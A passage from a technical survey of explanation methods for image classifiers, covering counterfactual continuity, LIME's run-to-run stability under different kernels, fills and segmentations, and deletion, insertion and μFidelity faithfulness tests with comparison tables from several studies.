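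Methods that vary continuously fail in the opposite way. Fokkema and colleagues tested several on a program that scored simple profile pictures by the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background. The program accepted pictures with a high enough score. When the two averages are equal, the gradient is zero, although either darkening or lightening the background would raise the score. For one rejected picture, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave 0 at every pixel. LIME with hand-drawn superpixels gave the whole picture the same positive value, but brightening everything equally does not change the score.

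In more than one dimension, a small change in the input can make the nearest counterfactual jump in any direction. Suppose a classifier accepts only the points outside a circle. Moving an input from just right of the centre to just left of it moves the nearest counterfactual from the right side of the circle to the left. At the centre, all points on the circle are equally near.

The theorem shows only that such functions exist, so a particular classifier may not be one. If the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that every blend of two accepted inputs is also accepted, the nearest counterfactual is unique and varies continuously with the input. Linear classifiers meet this condition. An image classifier is unlikely to, since it would have to recognise a dog in every blend of two dog photographs. Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict to arise in most non-trivial models.

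Inputs with several equally near counterfactuals are rare in the sense that they have zero volume in the classification setting. However, any image close to one of them has close neighbours with very different explanations. One remedy is to return every option. For the grey patch, the two changes are −0.29 and +0.31 at a brightness of 0.49, and −0.31 and +0.29 at 0.51, so the list barely changes. If a method can give only one answer and the aim is recourse, Fokkema and colleagues would give up continuity.

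*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a related conflict between models. When features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels often are, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the Rashomon property, the existence of equally good models that use the features differently. If one model relies more on the first of two correlated features and another relies more on the second, a single ranking cannot be faithful to both. The proof has been checked by computer, and the paper calculates the size of the effect for boosted trees, the lasso and random forests.

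### How far the theorems favour counterfactuals

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers complete and linear attributions, so it does not apply to counterfactuals. A counterfactual also has an advantage over a predicted effect, because the classifier has been run on the altered image and the result is known. It is one of the direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

This guarantee covers a single input, and a slight change to the earlier argument shows that it does not determine how the score responds to small changes in that input. Suppose two classifiers give a pixel of brightness 0.5 a score of 0.4, and both scores first reach the threshold of 0.5 when the brightness is 0.7. One score rises steadily, while the other drops to 0.1 before rising steeply. Both classifiers have the same counterfactual, but a small increase in brightness raises one score and lowers the other, so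 a user who sees only the counterfactual can only guess which will happen.

The nearest counterfactual also guarantees that every input closer to the original keeps the original's class. But the methods that generate counterfactual images do not prove that they have found the nearest one. The nearest one is usually an adversarial example, so a method that is restricted to realistic images gives up this guarantee.

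Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extended the criticism to counterfactuals in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the functions that a user considers possible and that agree with the classifier's prediction for one input. An explanation is informative if the functions that also match the explanation form a less complex set. They use Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well a set of functions can fit random labels. If the user considers every differentiable function possible, neither gradients nor counterfactuals are informative.

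Counterfactuals become informative if the classifier is Lipschitz. For example, if the score changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance and the counterfactual scores 0.1 above the threshold, every input within 0.2 of the counterfactual receives the same decision. A counterfactual exactly at the threshold has no such margin, which is a reason to use methods like GANterfactual that aim for a probability well beyond the threshold. Gradients need a stronger condition that limits both the slope and how quickly it changes. Günther and colleagues also propose that developers disclose such properties or confirm that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood. Their analysis covers tabular data, and they leave image classification for future work.

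The Lipschitz condition does not help integrated gradients or SHAP in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds when all the possible classifiers are Lipschitz. The comparison is not exact, because ruling out some complex functions is easier than predicting the effect of a particular change. Still, the condition gives counterfactuals a limited advantage if someone can establish how steep the classifier is.

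## How much explanations change when they are computed again

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients approach a fixed limit as the number of samples grows, but their bound is too loose to show how close the coefficients are to that limit with 1,000 samples. The practical way to find out is to run LIME several times on the same image and compare the results.

### Three sources of variation

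Two LIME runs can give different explanations because both the masks and the superpixels can change. The masks are random, and the LIME package picks a random seed for the segmentation algorithm unless the user sets one. The input may also change slightly, for example when someone saves the photograph again with stronger compression.

Researchers hold the segmentation fixed to isolate the effect of the masks, then compare lists of superpixels. The Jaccard index is the number of superpixels shared by both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two top-20 lists that share 16 superpixels therefore score 16/24 = 0.67. Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings and gives 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Kendall's W measures agreement among many rankings on a scale from 0 to 1.

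None of these can compare runs with different segmentations, because superpixel 12 in one run may have no counterpart in the next. That would require assigning each superpixel's coefficient to its pixels and comparing the resulting heatmaps. The repeated-run experiments below all hold the segmentation fixed, so they probably understate how much an explanation can change in an ordinary rerun.

For changes to the input, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation $\varphi$ by the change in the image and look for the worst case nearby:

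$$L(x) = \max_{0 < \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\varphi(x') - \varphi(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}$$

### How much noise random masks add

Random masks make explanations vary between runs only when the surrogate fits the classifier imperfectly. If each bicycle wheel independently adds 0.45 to the score, least squares gives the coefficients 0.45, 0.45 and 0 for almost any set of masks, so the runs match. If the score rises only when both wheels are visible, the linear surrogate is off by 0.225 on every mask, and the coefficients depend on which masks are drawn.

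For coin-flip masks with equal sample weights, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly

$$\frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the typical error of the surrogate and $n$ the number of samples. With $s = 0.225$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this gives 0.014. Both wheels, at 0.45, will rank above the frame, at 0, in practically every run. Which wheel ranks first is a coin toss.

With the same standard error, two superpixels whose true coefficients differ by 0.05 swap ranks in fewer than 1 run in 100. If the coefficients differ by only 0.005, they swap in about 40 runs in 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. Finer segmentations make swaps more common because they divide the score among more superpixels, which leaves smaller gaps between the coefficients.

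### The narrow-kernel account

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) reported much larger variation. They explained a ResNet18's predictions on 100 ImageNet photographs, with ten random seeds for each photograph and the segmentation fixed. With more than 2,000 samples, LIME's top-20 lists had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, meaning two runs shared 11 or 12 of their 20 superpixels. With 50 superpixels in the image, picking 20 at random would give about 0.25.

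Tan and colleagues attribute the changes in LIME's explanations between runs to its kernel. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the kernel's weights to make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". But according to *02 understanding lime*, a set of reading notes on the Ribeiro paper, this robustness depends on the choice of kernel.

The formula in the GLIME paper uses the Euclidean distance between the mask $z$ and the all-visible mask $\mathbf{1}$:

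$$\pi(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{1} - z\|_2^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

For masks of ones and zeros, the squared distance is the number of hidden superpixels, $h$. At a width of $\sigma = 0.25$, the weight is $e^{-16h}$, so each additional hidden superpixel divides the weight by about nine million. With 20 superpixels, a copy that hides half of them has a weight of $e^{-160}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-70}$.

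Such weights leave the regression with almost no data. Among 1,000 coin-flip masks for 20 superpixels, the one closest to the original image typically hides three superpixels and has a weight of about $10^{-21}$. The ridge penalty of strength 1 then outweighs the data and pushes all coefficients towards zero. If hiding those three superpixels lowers the score, they receive the largest of the tiny remaining coefficients, whether or not each of them matters. The ranking changes in the next run because the closest mask hides a different set of superpixels.

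This account does not apply to default LIME, because the released code uses cosine distance. With that distance, a copy with half its superpixels hidden has a weight of 0.50, regardless of how many superpixels there are. The table compares the two distances for an image with 20 superpixels.

| Hidden superpixels | Euclidean distance, formula of Tan and colleagues | Cosine distance, released LIME code |
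|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.995 |
| 10 | $3 \times 10^{-70}$ | 0.50 |
| 19 | $10^{-132}$ | 0.008 |

(LIME's kernel takes a square root, as does the one in DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries*, but the formula of Tan and colleagues does not. With the square root, the half-hidden weight under Euclidean distance would be about $10^{-35}$, which is still negligible.)

Tan and colleagues state in their appendix that they set the distance to Euclidean, following a recommendation in the 2016 paper. They kept the width of 0.25, which the package pairs with cosine distance. A user who changes only the distance will get the same instability. DEEL-AI, whose LIME code defaults to Euclidean distance, warns users to adapt the width to the size of the input, because otherwise all the weights can fall close to 0. Barrera-Vicent, Paluzo-Hidalgo and Gutiérrez-Naranjo examine how to match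 the width to the distance in *The metric-aware kernel-width choice for LIME*.

The experiments with a kernel width of 5 come closest to default LIME. At that width, most samples of an image with 40 superpixels have a weight of around 0.45, and Tan and colleagues found that removing the kernel or the penalty made little difference. A version of LIME that draws almost the same masks but weights them equally had a top-20 Jaccard index of 0.661 with 1,024 samples, which means that two runs shared about 16 of their top 20 superpixels. Sampling error is enough to explain the remaining disagreement.

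### Sampling closer to the image

The remedy that Tan and colleagues propose is to draw copies near the original in the first place, instead of drawing distant copies and then discounting them. Their binomial version keeps each superpixel visible with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and gives all samples equal weight. It approaches the same coefficients as LIME with the Euclidean kernel. To come within $\epsilon$ of the limit, a sufficient number of samples for LIME grows with $d^9\,2^{8d}\,e^{8/\sigma^2}/\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of superpixels. For the binomial version, the corresponding expression is $d^5\,e^{4/\sigma^2}/\epsilon^2$, which no longer grows exponentially with $d$. Both are upper bounds, so the comparison does not prove that LIME needs more samples, but the experiments point the same way.

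At a width of 0.25, the binomial version reached a top-20 Jaccard index of 0.952 with 128 samples and 0.998 with 1,024, but this near-perfect agreement is no evidence of a good explanation. At that width, the formula keeps each superpixel visible with a probability of 0.9999999. With 84 superpixels and 1,024 samples, only about 1 run in 100 would contain any altered copies of the image. A regression on identical copies returns the same coefficients every time and carries no information about which superpixels matter. The reported scores are slightly below 1, so the code may have drawn masks somewhat differently. At a width of 0.5, where masks hide about 2 per cent of the superpixels, agreement with 1,024 samples was 0.772.

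Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of hiding parts of it, so it needs no fill value. With 1,024 samples, its agreement was between 0.910 and 0.915 at all four widths. However, its coefficients describe how the score responds to noise, so they measure something different from LIME's.

Other variants change a different step of the method:

- S-LIME uses a hypothesis test to decide how many samples a stable explanation needs. Tan and colleagues note that this greatly increases computing time.
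- ALIME measures the distance between copies in the code of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, its agreement at a width of 0.25 rose from 0.618 with 128 samples to 0.803 with 1,024.
- DLIME has no random sampling. It clusters the training data, finds the cluster nearest to the input and fits the linear model to that. Tan and colleagues warn that the result may be a poor local approximation.
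- BayLIME, by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), combines the regression with a prior guess about each coefficient, which may come from another explanation method.

BayLIME makes explanations more stable by taking a weighted average of each estimated coefficient and a prior guess. Suppose two runs estimate a bicycle wheel's coefficient as 0.43 and 0.47, and the prior guess is 0.30. If the guess counts as much as the data, the results are 0.365 and 0.385. The difference between runs has halved, but both results are now further from 0.45, the limit that the estimates approach with more samples. With a strong enough prior, both runs would give 0.30 regardless of the classifier.

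The stratified sampling of Rashid and colleagues addresses a problem that default LIME does have: the classifier may give all the half-hidden copies almost the same score. To make every count of visible superpixels equally likely, they draw a number $q$ between 0 and 1 for each mask and keep each superpixel with probability $q$. Their correction factor for a mask with $v$ of $k$ superpixels visible is

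$$\frac{(k+1)\binom{k}{v}}{2^k}$$

Compared with coin-flip sampling, the scores of the copies covered a wider range, the coefficients differed more from one another, and $R^2$ was higher on average across 150 ImageNet photographs with 50 to 200 superpixels each. For the hyena photograph, the averaged heatmaps highlighted roughly the same spot whether the image was divided into 50 or 200 superpixels.

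Rashid and colleagues did not measure agreement between runs, which the new scheme could even reduce. With 84 superpixels, the correction factor is 7.4 for masks that show half of them and 0.00014 for masks that show three quarters. The new scheme was meant to supply copies near the original, but the correction removes most of their influence. It also concentrates the weight on so few samples that 1,000 carry about as much information as 190 equally weighted ones. Some of the greater spread between coefficients may be noise. Rashid and colleagues mention the alternative of giving every count of visible superpixels equal weight, but did not test it.

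### Ten runs on each of 100 photographs

A later experiment found much better agreement between runs of default LIME. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) explained an InceptionV3 network's predictions on 100 ImageNet photographs, with ten runs per photograph and the segmentation fixed. For each photograph, they took the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients, ignoring sign, and used Kendall's W to measure how consistent their rankings were across runs.

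Lindl and colleagues compared three ways of filling the hidden superpixels. LIME uses each superpixel's mean colour. LIME-G uses DeepFill, a generative network that generates content to match the surroundings. LILI, their own variant, uses a newer network called LaMa and can also widen the hidden region by a few pixels. In one of their examples, a thin rim of some rose hips remained visible around the mask, and LaMa painted the rose hips back in. Widening the mask prevented this. In the stability test, LIME-G and LILI both used masks widened by 5 pixels.

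The last column of the table converts W into the average Spearman correlation between two runs, which for ten runs is $(10W - 1)/9$.

| Variant | Mean W | Standard deviation across images | Average correlation between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.889 | 0.080 | 0.88 |
| LILI | 0.852 | 0.109 | 0.84 |
| LIME-G | 0.723 | 0.184 | 0.69 |

Lindl and colleagues suggest two reasons why generated content lowers agreement. The generated fill for one superpixel depends on which others the mask hides, whereas a mean-colour fill is always the same. Widened masks also overlap, so hiding one superpixel alters its neighbours. A linear surrogate cannot represent the interactions that both effects create between superpixels, and its poorer fit increases sampling error.

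Some of this interaction is useful. If an object covers two superpixels, the generator may reconstruct it from either half, so the object disappears only when the mask hides both. The classifier's score then behaves like the score of the bicycle classifier that needs to see only one wheel. LILI and LIME-G both used widening, so it cannot explain the gap between them. On a standard measure of distance from real photographs, DeepFill's images were further away (56.5) than images filled with the mean colour (30.5) or by LaMa (6.7). Visible artefacts in DeepFill's images may have made the classifier's scores more erratic.

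LIME's 0.889 is compatible with the reports of instability. Tan and colleagues used a kernel that left the regression with hardly any data, while Lindl and colleagues used the defaults. The scores also measure different things. Suppose that 10 of 84 superpixels clearly matter and the other 74 have coefficients near zero. Every run may rank the ten in the same order, giving a W of 1. But a top-20 list also includes ten of the other 74, and noise determines which ones. Two such lists share about 11 superpixels, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.4.

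Tan and colleagues saw a similar pattern for shorter lists, including the single top superpixel, so the choice of measure does not account for their result. But because the ten superpixels were chosen for their large coefficients, their W of 0.889 is weak evidence of how stable the rest of the heatmap is. A user can expect the few strongest superpixels of a default LIME map to recur, but the order of the weaker ones can change from run to run.

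### Segmentation

The choice of segmentation affects agreement between runs at least as much as the fill does. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 classes, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared two superpixel algorithms, quickshift (LIME's default) and SLIC, with regular grids and with boxes that character recognition software placed around blocks of text.

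| Regions | Average number agreement between runs (Spearman) | $R^2$ of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 |
| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the better scores partly to regions that match the layout of the page, but the number of regions seems to matter more. The most stable explanations came from a 4 × 4 grid, which does not follow the text and has only 16 coefficients to estimate. Agreement fell steadily as the grid around the text boxes became finer. Images with more regions also needed more samples before their explanations became stable.

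The 0.432 for quickshift is far below the 0.88 from the photographs, although both experiments used quickshift to draw superpixels. Spearman's correlation here covers every region on the page, including many whose coefficients are close to zero and whose order is mostly noise. Telnoff and colleagues also used black fill, Euclidean distance with a width of 1, and no penalty, so their figures do not apply to LIME with its default settings.

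Drawing more samples brings LIME's coefficients closer to a limit, but that limit depends on the segmentation. Splitting the bicycle's front wheel into two superpixels changes the wheel's coefficient even if LIME uses every possible mask. Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work on natural photographs in which segmentation also substantially affected the quality of explanations.

### Small changes to the input

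Most saliency methods involve no random sampling, so the plain gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and LRP produce the same map each time for a given network and image, apart from rounding. SmoothGrad is an exception because it averages gradients over copies of the image with random noise added. Even methods without random sampling can produce very different maps for two images that look identical.

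Suppose a classifier's score is the larger of the brightness values of two image regions, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. If the image changes from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.50), the score stays at 0.50. The table shows the attributions for the two regions, with black as the baseline and fill value.

| Method | Image (0.50, 0.49) | Image (0.49, 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
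| Integrated gradients | 0.50 and 0 | 0 and 0.50 |
| Occlusion | 0.01 and 0 | 0 and 0.01 |
| LIME, all four masks, equal weights | 0.255 and 0.245 | 0.245 and 0.255 |

The gradient changes 100 times as much as the image, integrated gradients change 50 times as much, and occlusion and LIME change exactly as much as the image. Averaging over masks that hide one region or the other helps keep LIME's change small here.

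Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* that trained networks have the same weakness. They found image changes too small to notice that moved the highlighted area without changing the predicted class. They succeeded against the plain gradient, integrated gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT. The networks they attacked are now old, but the problem remains, and *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proposes a remedy. The method averages simplified maps over many noisy copies of the image and guarantees, for individual pixels, that no image change below a certain size would switch them between important and unimportant. The guarantee covers only the averaged map, not the original.

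Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found LIME and SHAP less robust than gradient methods, which seems to contradict the example above. This may be partly because their measure also includes noise from random masks. In the example, 1,000 coin-flip masks would give each of LIME's coefficients a standard error of about 0.008, even if the two images were identical. Dividing this noise by the distance between the images gives a larger ratio the closer the images are. A slight change to the image can also shift the superpixel boundaries. Measuring sensitivity to the input alone requires using the same masks and segmentation for both images.

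Diffusion-based counterfactual methods such as DiME and ACE add random noise before they edit the image, so a new seed can lead to a different edit. The counterfactual found by Wachter and colleagues' search can depend on where the search starts. A trained translator like GANterfactual, or an invertible network, can return the same image every time, although retraining may produce a different one. Even without randomness, the nearest counterfactual can change a lot when the input changes slightly. Fokkema and colleagues proved that for some classifiers, no method can avoid such large changes and still always point to a change in the input that would alter the prediction when one is available.

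### Error or several valid answers

Variation between runs is an error when there is one correct value to estimate. Once the user has fixed the segmentation, fill value and kernel, LIME's coefficients converge to a single value as the number of samples grows, and any difference from that value is sampling error. More samples reduce this error, and repeated runs show how much remains.

Changing the fill value, by contrast, changes the explanation that the method converges to as the number of samples grows. Tan and colleagues compared explanations based on black, white, red, blue, yellow and mean-colour fill. With more than 2,000 samples, the Jaccard index for the most important superpixel stayed below 0.7. If these experiments also used the narrow Euclidean kernel, some of the disagreement was sampling noise. The rest comes from the choice of fill, because a superpixel can matter a lot compared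 with black and very little compared with its own mean colour.

An image can have several correct counterfactuals. For the classifier that needs both bicycle wheels, one seed may remove the front wheel and another the back wheel. Running the classifier on both images confirms that each change alters the decision. Together, the images show that removing either wheel is enough to change the decision, which neither image shows alone. Some methods are designed to produce such alternatives. The same check also exposes failures, such as an edit that leaves the decision unchanged.

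The gradient jumps between (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50), but it is also correct at both points, since the score depends only on the brighter region each time. The map would mislead a reader who took it as a general account of what the classifier uses. Comparing maps for several slightly altered images would show that both regions can determine the score.

### Stable but wrong

Fixing the random seeds makes LIME give the same explanation every time, but doesn't make that explanation more accurate. Using every possible mask removes sampling error, but for the classifier that needs both wheels, LIME still gives each wheel a weight of 0.45, even though hiding either one lowers the score by 0.9.

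The fill value can cause the same problem. If an important superpixel resembles its fill, the weight LIME gives it approaches a value near zero as samples are added, so more samples only make LIME return the wrong answer more consistently. Lindl and colleagues tried eight fixed fills, including black, the superpixel's mean colour and colours taken from its neighbours, on a photograph of a band-aid. None of the eight explanations ranked the band-aid first. LILI's did, although its agreement between runs was lower than LIME's on average. They chose the photograph because default LIME failed on it, so it shows that such errors occur but not how often they do.

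Segmentation can hide a shortcut in the same way. Many RVL-CDIP documents carry an identification code that reveals their class, and earlier researchers had found that networks rely on it. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents and found 15 where LIME with text boxes ranked the code first. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions for only 5 of those 15. For the other 10, its average rank was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues explain that SLIC tends to merge the small code with the background around it. The comparison favours text boxes because the 15 documents were selected by their text-box rankings, and those rankings do not prove that the network used the code. But if it did, rerunning LIME with the same SLIC regions would not have revealed the code.

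## Tests of faithfulness by removing pixels and planting features

A stable explanation can still be wrong, so researchers also test faithfulness directly, mainly with two tests. In one, they remove the pixels an explanation ranks highest and record how the classifier's score changes. In the other, they train a classifier on images with a planted feature and check whether the explanation marks it.

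### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the two most common removal tests in *RISE*, along with an attribution method of the same name. Like LIME, the method hides random parts of the image, but it does not fit a surrogate model. It scores each pixel by the average class probability over the masked copies in which that pixel is visible.

For a deletion curve, the tester replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a fill value, a few at a time, and records the score after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the score should drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For an insertion curve, the tester starts with an image of only fill values and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, and a larger area is better.

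Suppose a classifier recognises dogs, and an explanation ranks a photograph's four equal-sized superpixels in this order: head, body, ball and grass.

| Step | Hidden so far | Score (deletion) | Visible so far | Score (insertion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0.9 | Nothing | 0.1 |
| 1 | Head | 0.4 | Head | 0.5 |
| 2 | Head, body | 0.1 | Head, body | 0.8 |
| 3 | Head, body, ball | 0.1 | Head, body, ball | 0.9 |
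| 4 | Everything | 0.1 | Everything | 0.9 |

The area under each curve is the average of the midpoints between neighbouring scores. For deletion this is $(0.65 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.10)/4 = 0.275$, and for insertion it is $(0.30 + 0.65 + 0.85 + 0.90)/4 = 0.675$.

Showing only the head is the same as hiding the grass, the ball and the body. If both tests use the same fill, the insertion score of a ranking is therefore the deletion score of the reversed ranking. Reversing a random order gives another random order, so the insertion score minus the deletion score is 0 on average for a random ranking, compared with 0.4 in the example.

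In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) prove a similar identity, in which the two areas always add up to 1. But their deletion formula removes the lowest-ranked features first, so it traces the insertion curve backwards. They also note that testers usually follow Petsiuk and colleagues in using black for deletion and a blur for insertion, in which case neither identity holds.

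For some classifiers, no ranking of patches is best at every step. Suppose patch A alone gives a score of 0.5 and patches B and C give 0.1 each, but B and C together give 0.9 and every other pair gives 0.5. The best single patch is A and the best pair is B and C, so a ranking that starts with A cannot have the best pair as its first two patches. Møller and colleagues show that one ranking can be best throughout if each best set contains the one before it. A heatmap gives each patch a single place in the order, so it cannot represent the best sets when this condition fails.

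### μFidelity

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) proposed a test that uses the values of an attribution as well as their order. The tester hides many random sets of pixels $S$ and computes the correlation between the attribution that each set contains and the drop in score that hiding it causes:

$$\mu F = \operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\;\; f(x) - f(x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced})\Big)$$

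For the bicycle classifier that needs both wheels, LIME with equal weights gives each wheel a coefficient of 0.45 and the frame 0. Hiding either wheel alone lowers the score by 0.9, and hiding the frame alone doesn't change it. The correlation between coefficients and score drops over single superpixels is therefore 1, although each wheel's coefficient is half the true drop. If the tester also hides pairs, the correlation falls to 0.77, because hiding both wheels lowers the score no more than hiding one, while the sum of their coefficients is twice as large.

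### Scores on the same networks

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, scored attributions on several networks trained on ImageNet, including ResNet-101, a convolutional network, and ViT-L and Swin-L, which are vision transformers. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and use attention to combine information between them. For each network, the study used five correctly classified photographs from each of the 1,000 classes. The formulas for both tests set removed pixels to zero.

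| Method | Runs of the network per image | ResNet-101: deletion, insertion | ViT-L: deletion, insertion | Swin-L: deletion, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1, plus 1 backward pass | 0.115, 0.261 | 0.350, 0.354 | 0.289, 0.418 |
| Integrated gradients | 80, plus 80 backward passes | 0.052, 0.148 | 0.153, 0.240 | 0.307, 0.420 |
| KernelSHAP | 1,000 | 0.194, 0.288 | 0.416, 0.494 | 0.430, 0.479 |
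| RISE | 500 | 0.110, 0.492 | 0.195, 0.618 | 0.334, 0.566 |

For ResNet-101, the best of the four methods depends on the metric, even on the same photographs. Integrated gradients has the best deletion score but the worst insertion score, while RISE has the best insertion score. The plain gradient has the highest μFidelity score at 0.456, followed by RISE (0.383), integrated gradients (0.182) and KernelSHAP (0.140).

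Chen and colleagues do not report a random ranking, but subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score provides the missing reference point.

| Method | ResNet-101 | ViT-L | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking, on average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain gradient | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| RISE | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

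RISE scores best on all three networks. The plain gradient does no better than chance on ViT-L and worse than chance on the vision transformer version of CLIP, where its insertion score is 0.194 and its deletion score is 0.304.

Integrated gradients probably gets low deletion scores partly because it ranks single pixels, and the top ones tend to be scattered over the image. Blacking them out covers the photograph with speckles that disrupt patterns everywhere, and restoring them gives the network little to recognise. The deletion and insertion scores are therefore both low whether or not the ranking is good. RISE ranks smooth blobs, so both of its scores tend to be higher.

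A test on a ResNet-18 in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* supports the same conclusion. Removing pixels chosen by the plain gradient or by guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals during the backward pass, made the class score fall steeply, although these methods' maps located objects about as well as chance. The paper attributes the fall to grid-like patterns that damage the image. LRP and RISE did well on both pixel removal and localization, and Grad-CAM caused the smallest fall in score. The test used the simplified, noise-averaged maps that the paper can certify, so the original maps might behave differently.

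Chen and colleagues did not include LIME in their comparison, but Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) included it among the 15 methods they compared in *DeepFaith*. They used 20,000 ImageNet photographs, holding some out for testing, and removed a sixteenth of the image at each step. The mean rank is a method's average rank across ten faithfulness metrics, and lower is better.

| Method | ResNet-50: deletion, insertion | Mean rank | EfficientNet-B0: deletion, insertion | Mean rank |
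|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.169, 0.562 | 8.5 | 0.231, 0.593 | 6.6 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.164, 0.435 | 8.9 | 0.158, 0.554 | 5.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.088, 0.367 | 7.0 | 0.099, 0.404 | 6.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.078, 0.368 | 5.4 | 0.103, 0.397 | 7.0 |
| LRP | 0.096, 0.450 | 4.5 | 0.138, 0.506 | 5.0 |

LIME has the best insertion score in the table on both networks, but a worse deletion score than Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LRP. On ResNet-50 it ranked second of 15 methods on one correlation-based metric and second to last on another, which is essentially μFidelity. A paper that reported only one of these metrics could therefore rank LIME among the most faithful methods or the least.

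These figures are a poor guide to LIME at its default settings, because Guo, Ding and colleagues gave LIME and KernelSHAP only 10 masked copies per image instead of 1,000. A regression on 10 copies cannot separate the effects of dozens of superpixels. LIME still had the highest insertion score of all 15 methods on EfficientNet-B0, which is a reason to doubt the metric. The result does not carry over to transformers. On retinal scans, LIME's insertion score was close to the best for a ResNet (0.931 against 0.939) but the lowest of all 15 for DeiT, a vision transformer (0.689). KernelSHAP, with the same number of copies, scored 0.888 on DeiT. The study also has no random ranking for comparison.

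Both groups were also testing their own methods, which outperformed the others. Chen and colleagues search for superpixels that keep the network's confidence high when everything else is hidden, which is close to what an insertion curve measures. Their method reached an insertion score of 0.654 on ResNet-101, using 1,660 runs of the network per image. Guo, Ding and colleagues trained a network on other methods' explanations after discarding those that scored poorly on the same ten metrics. Møller and colleagues optimise for a metric most directly, by training their explainer to maximise the area under the insertion curve. A good score on a metric that a method has optimised is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score from a method designed without that metric.

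Other studies have also found disagreement. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They add that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

### Masked images lie off the data manifold

Halfway along a deletion curve, half of the photograph is black. The network was never trained on such images, so its score may fall because the image is unusual rather than because the deleted pixels contained evidence for the class.

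Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured the problem on a ResNet-50. They judged how unusual a masked image is by its distance, in the network's feature space, from the nearest ordinary image. They found that 80 per cent of the insertion score comes from images far from the data, while 80 per cent of the deletion score comes from a few early steps, when most of the photograph is still intact.

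Deletion has a different weakness, in that its ranking of more than 15 methods changed when Picard and colleagues changed the fill value. Insertion rankings hardly changed across 11 fills and 14,000 explanations. They do not take this as a sign of reliability, because insertion always starts from an unnatural image and favours whichever method moves the input away from unnatural images in the fewest steps.

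The choice of fill changes which pixel ranking is best, even for a linear classifier. Suppose two pixels have brightness 0.9 and 0.1, and the score is $x_1 + 3x_2$. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the score by 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so a good ranking puts the first pixel on top. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel moves the score by 0.5 on average for the first and 1.5 for the second, so the second pixel belongs on top. Picard and colleagues prove more generally that the best rankings come from integrated gradients, gradient × input, RISE and occlusion with zero fill, and from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad with added noise. Han and colleagues found the same split in experiments on tabular data.

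This partly answers whether removal tests favour methods built by masking. For a linear classifier, a method's result depends on whether it removes information in the same way as the test. Integrated gradients hides nothing, yet it does as well as occlusion if its baseline matches the test's fill. LIME with black fill would behave the same way, since Garreau and Mardaoui showed that its coefficients are then the weights multiplied by the pixel values.

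Results on deep networks do not show a general advantage for masking methods either. KernelSHAP, which relies entirely on masking, had the worst deletion score of the four methods on all three networks that Chen and colleagues tested. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), Grad-CAM beat RISE on deletion for three of four networks in tests on 200 photographs of defective products from the MVTec AD dataset.

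| Score | ResNet18 | Swin-Tiny | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Grad-CAM | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Deletion, RISE | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Insertion, Grad-CAM | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
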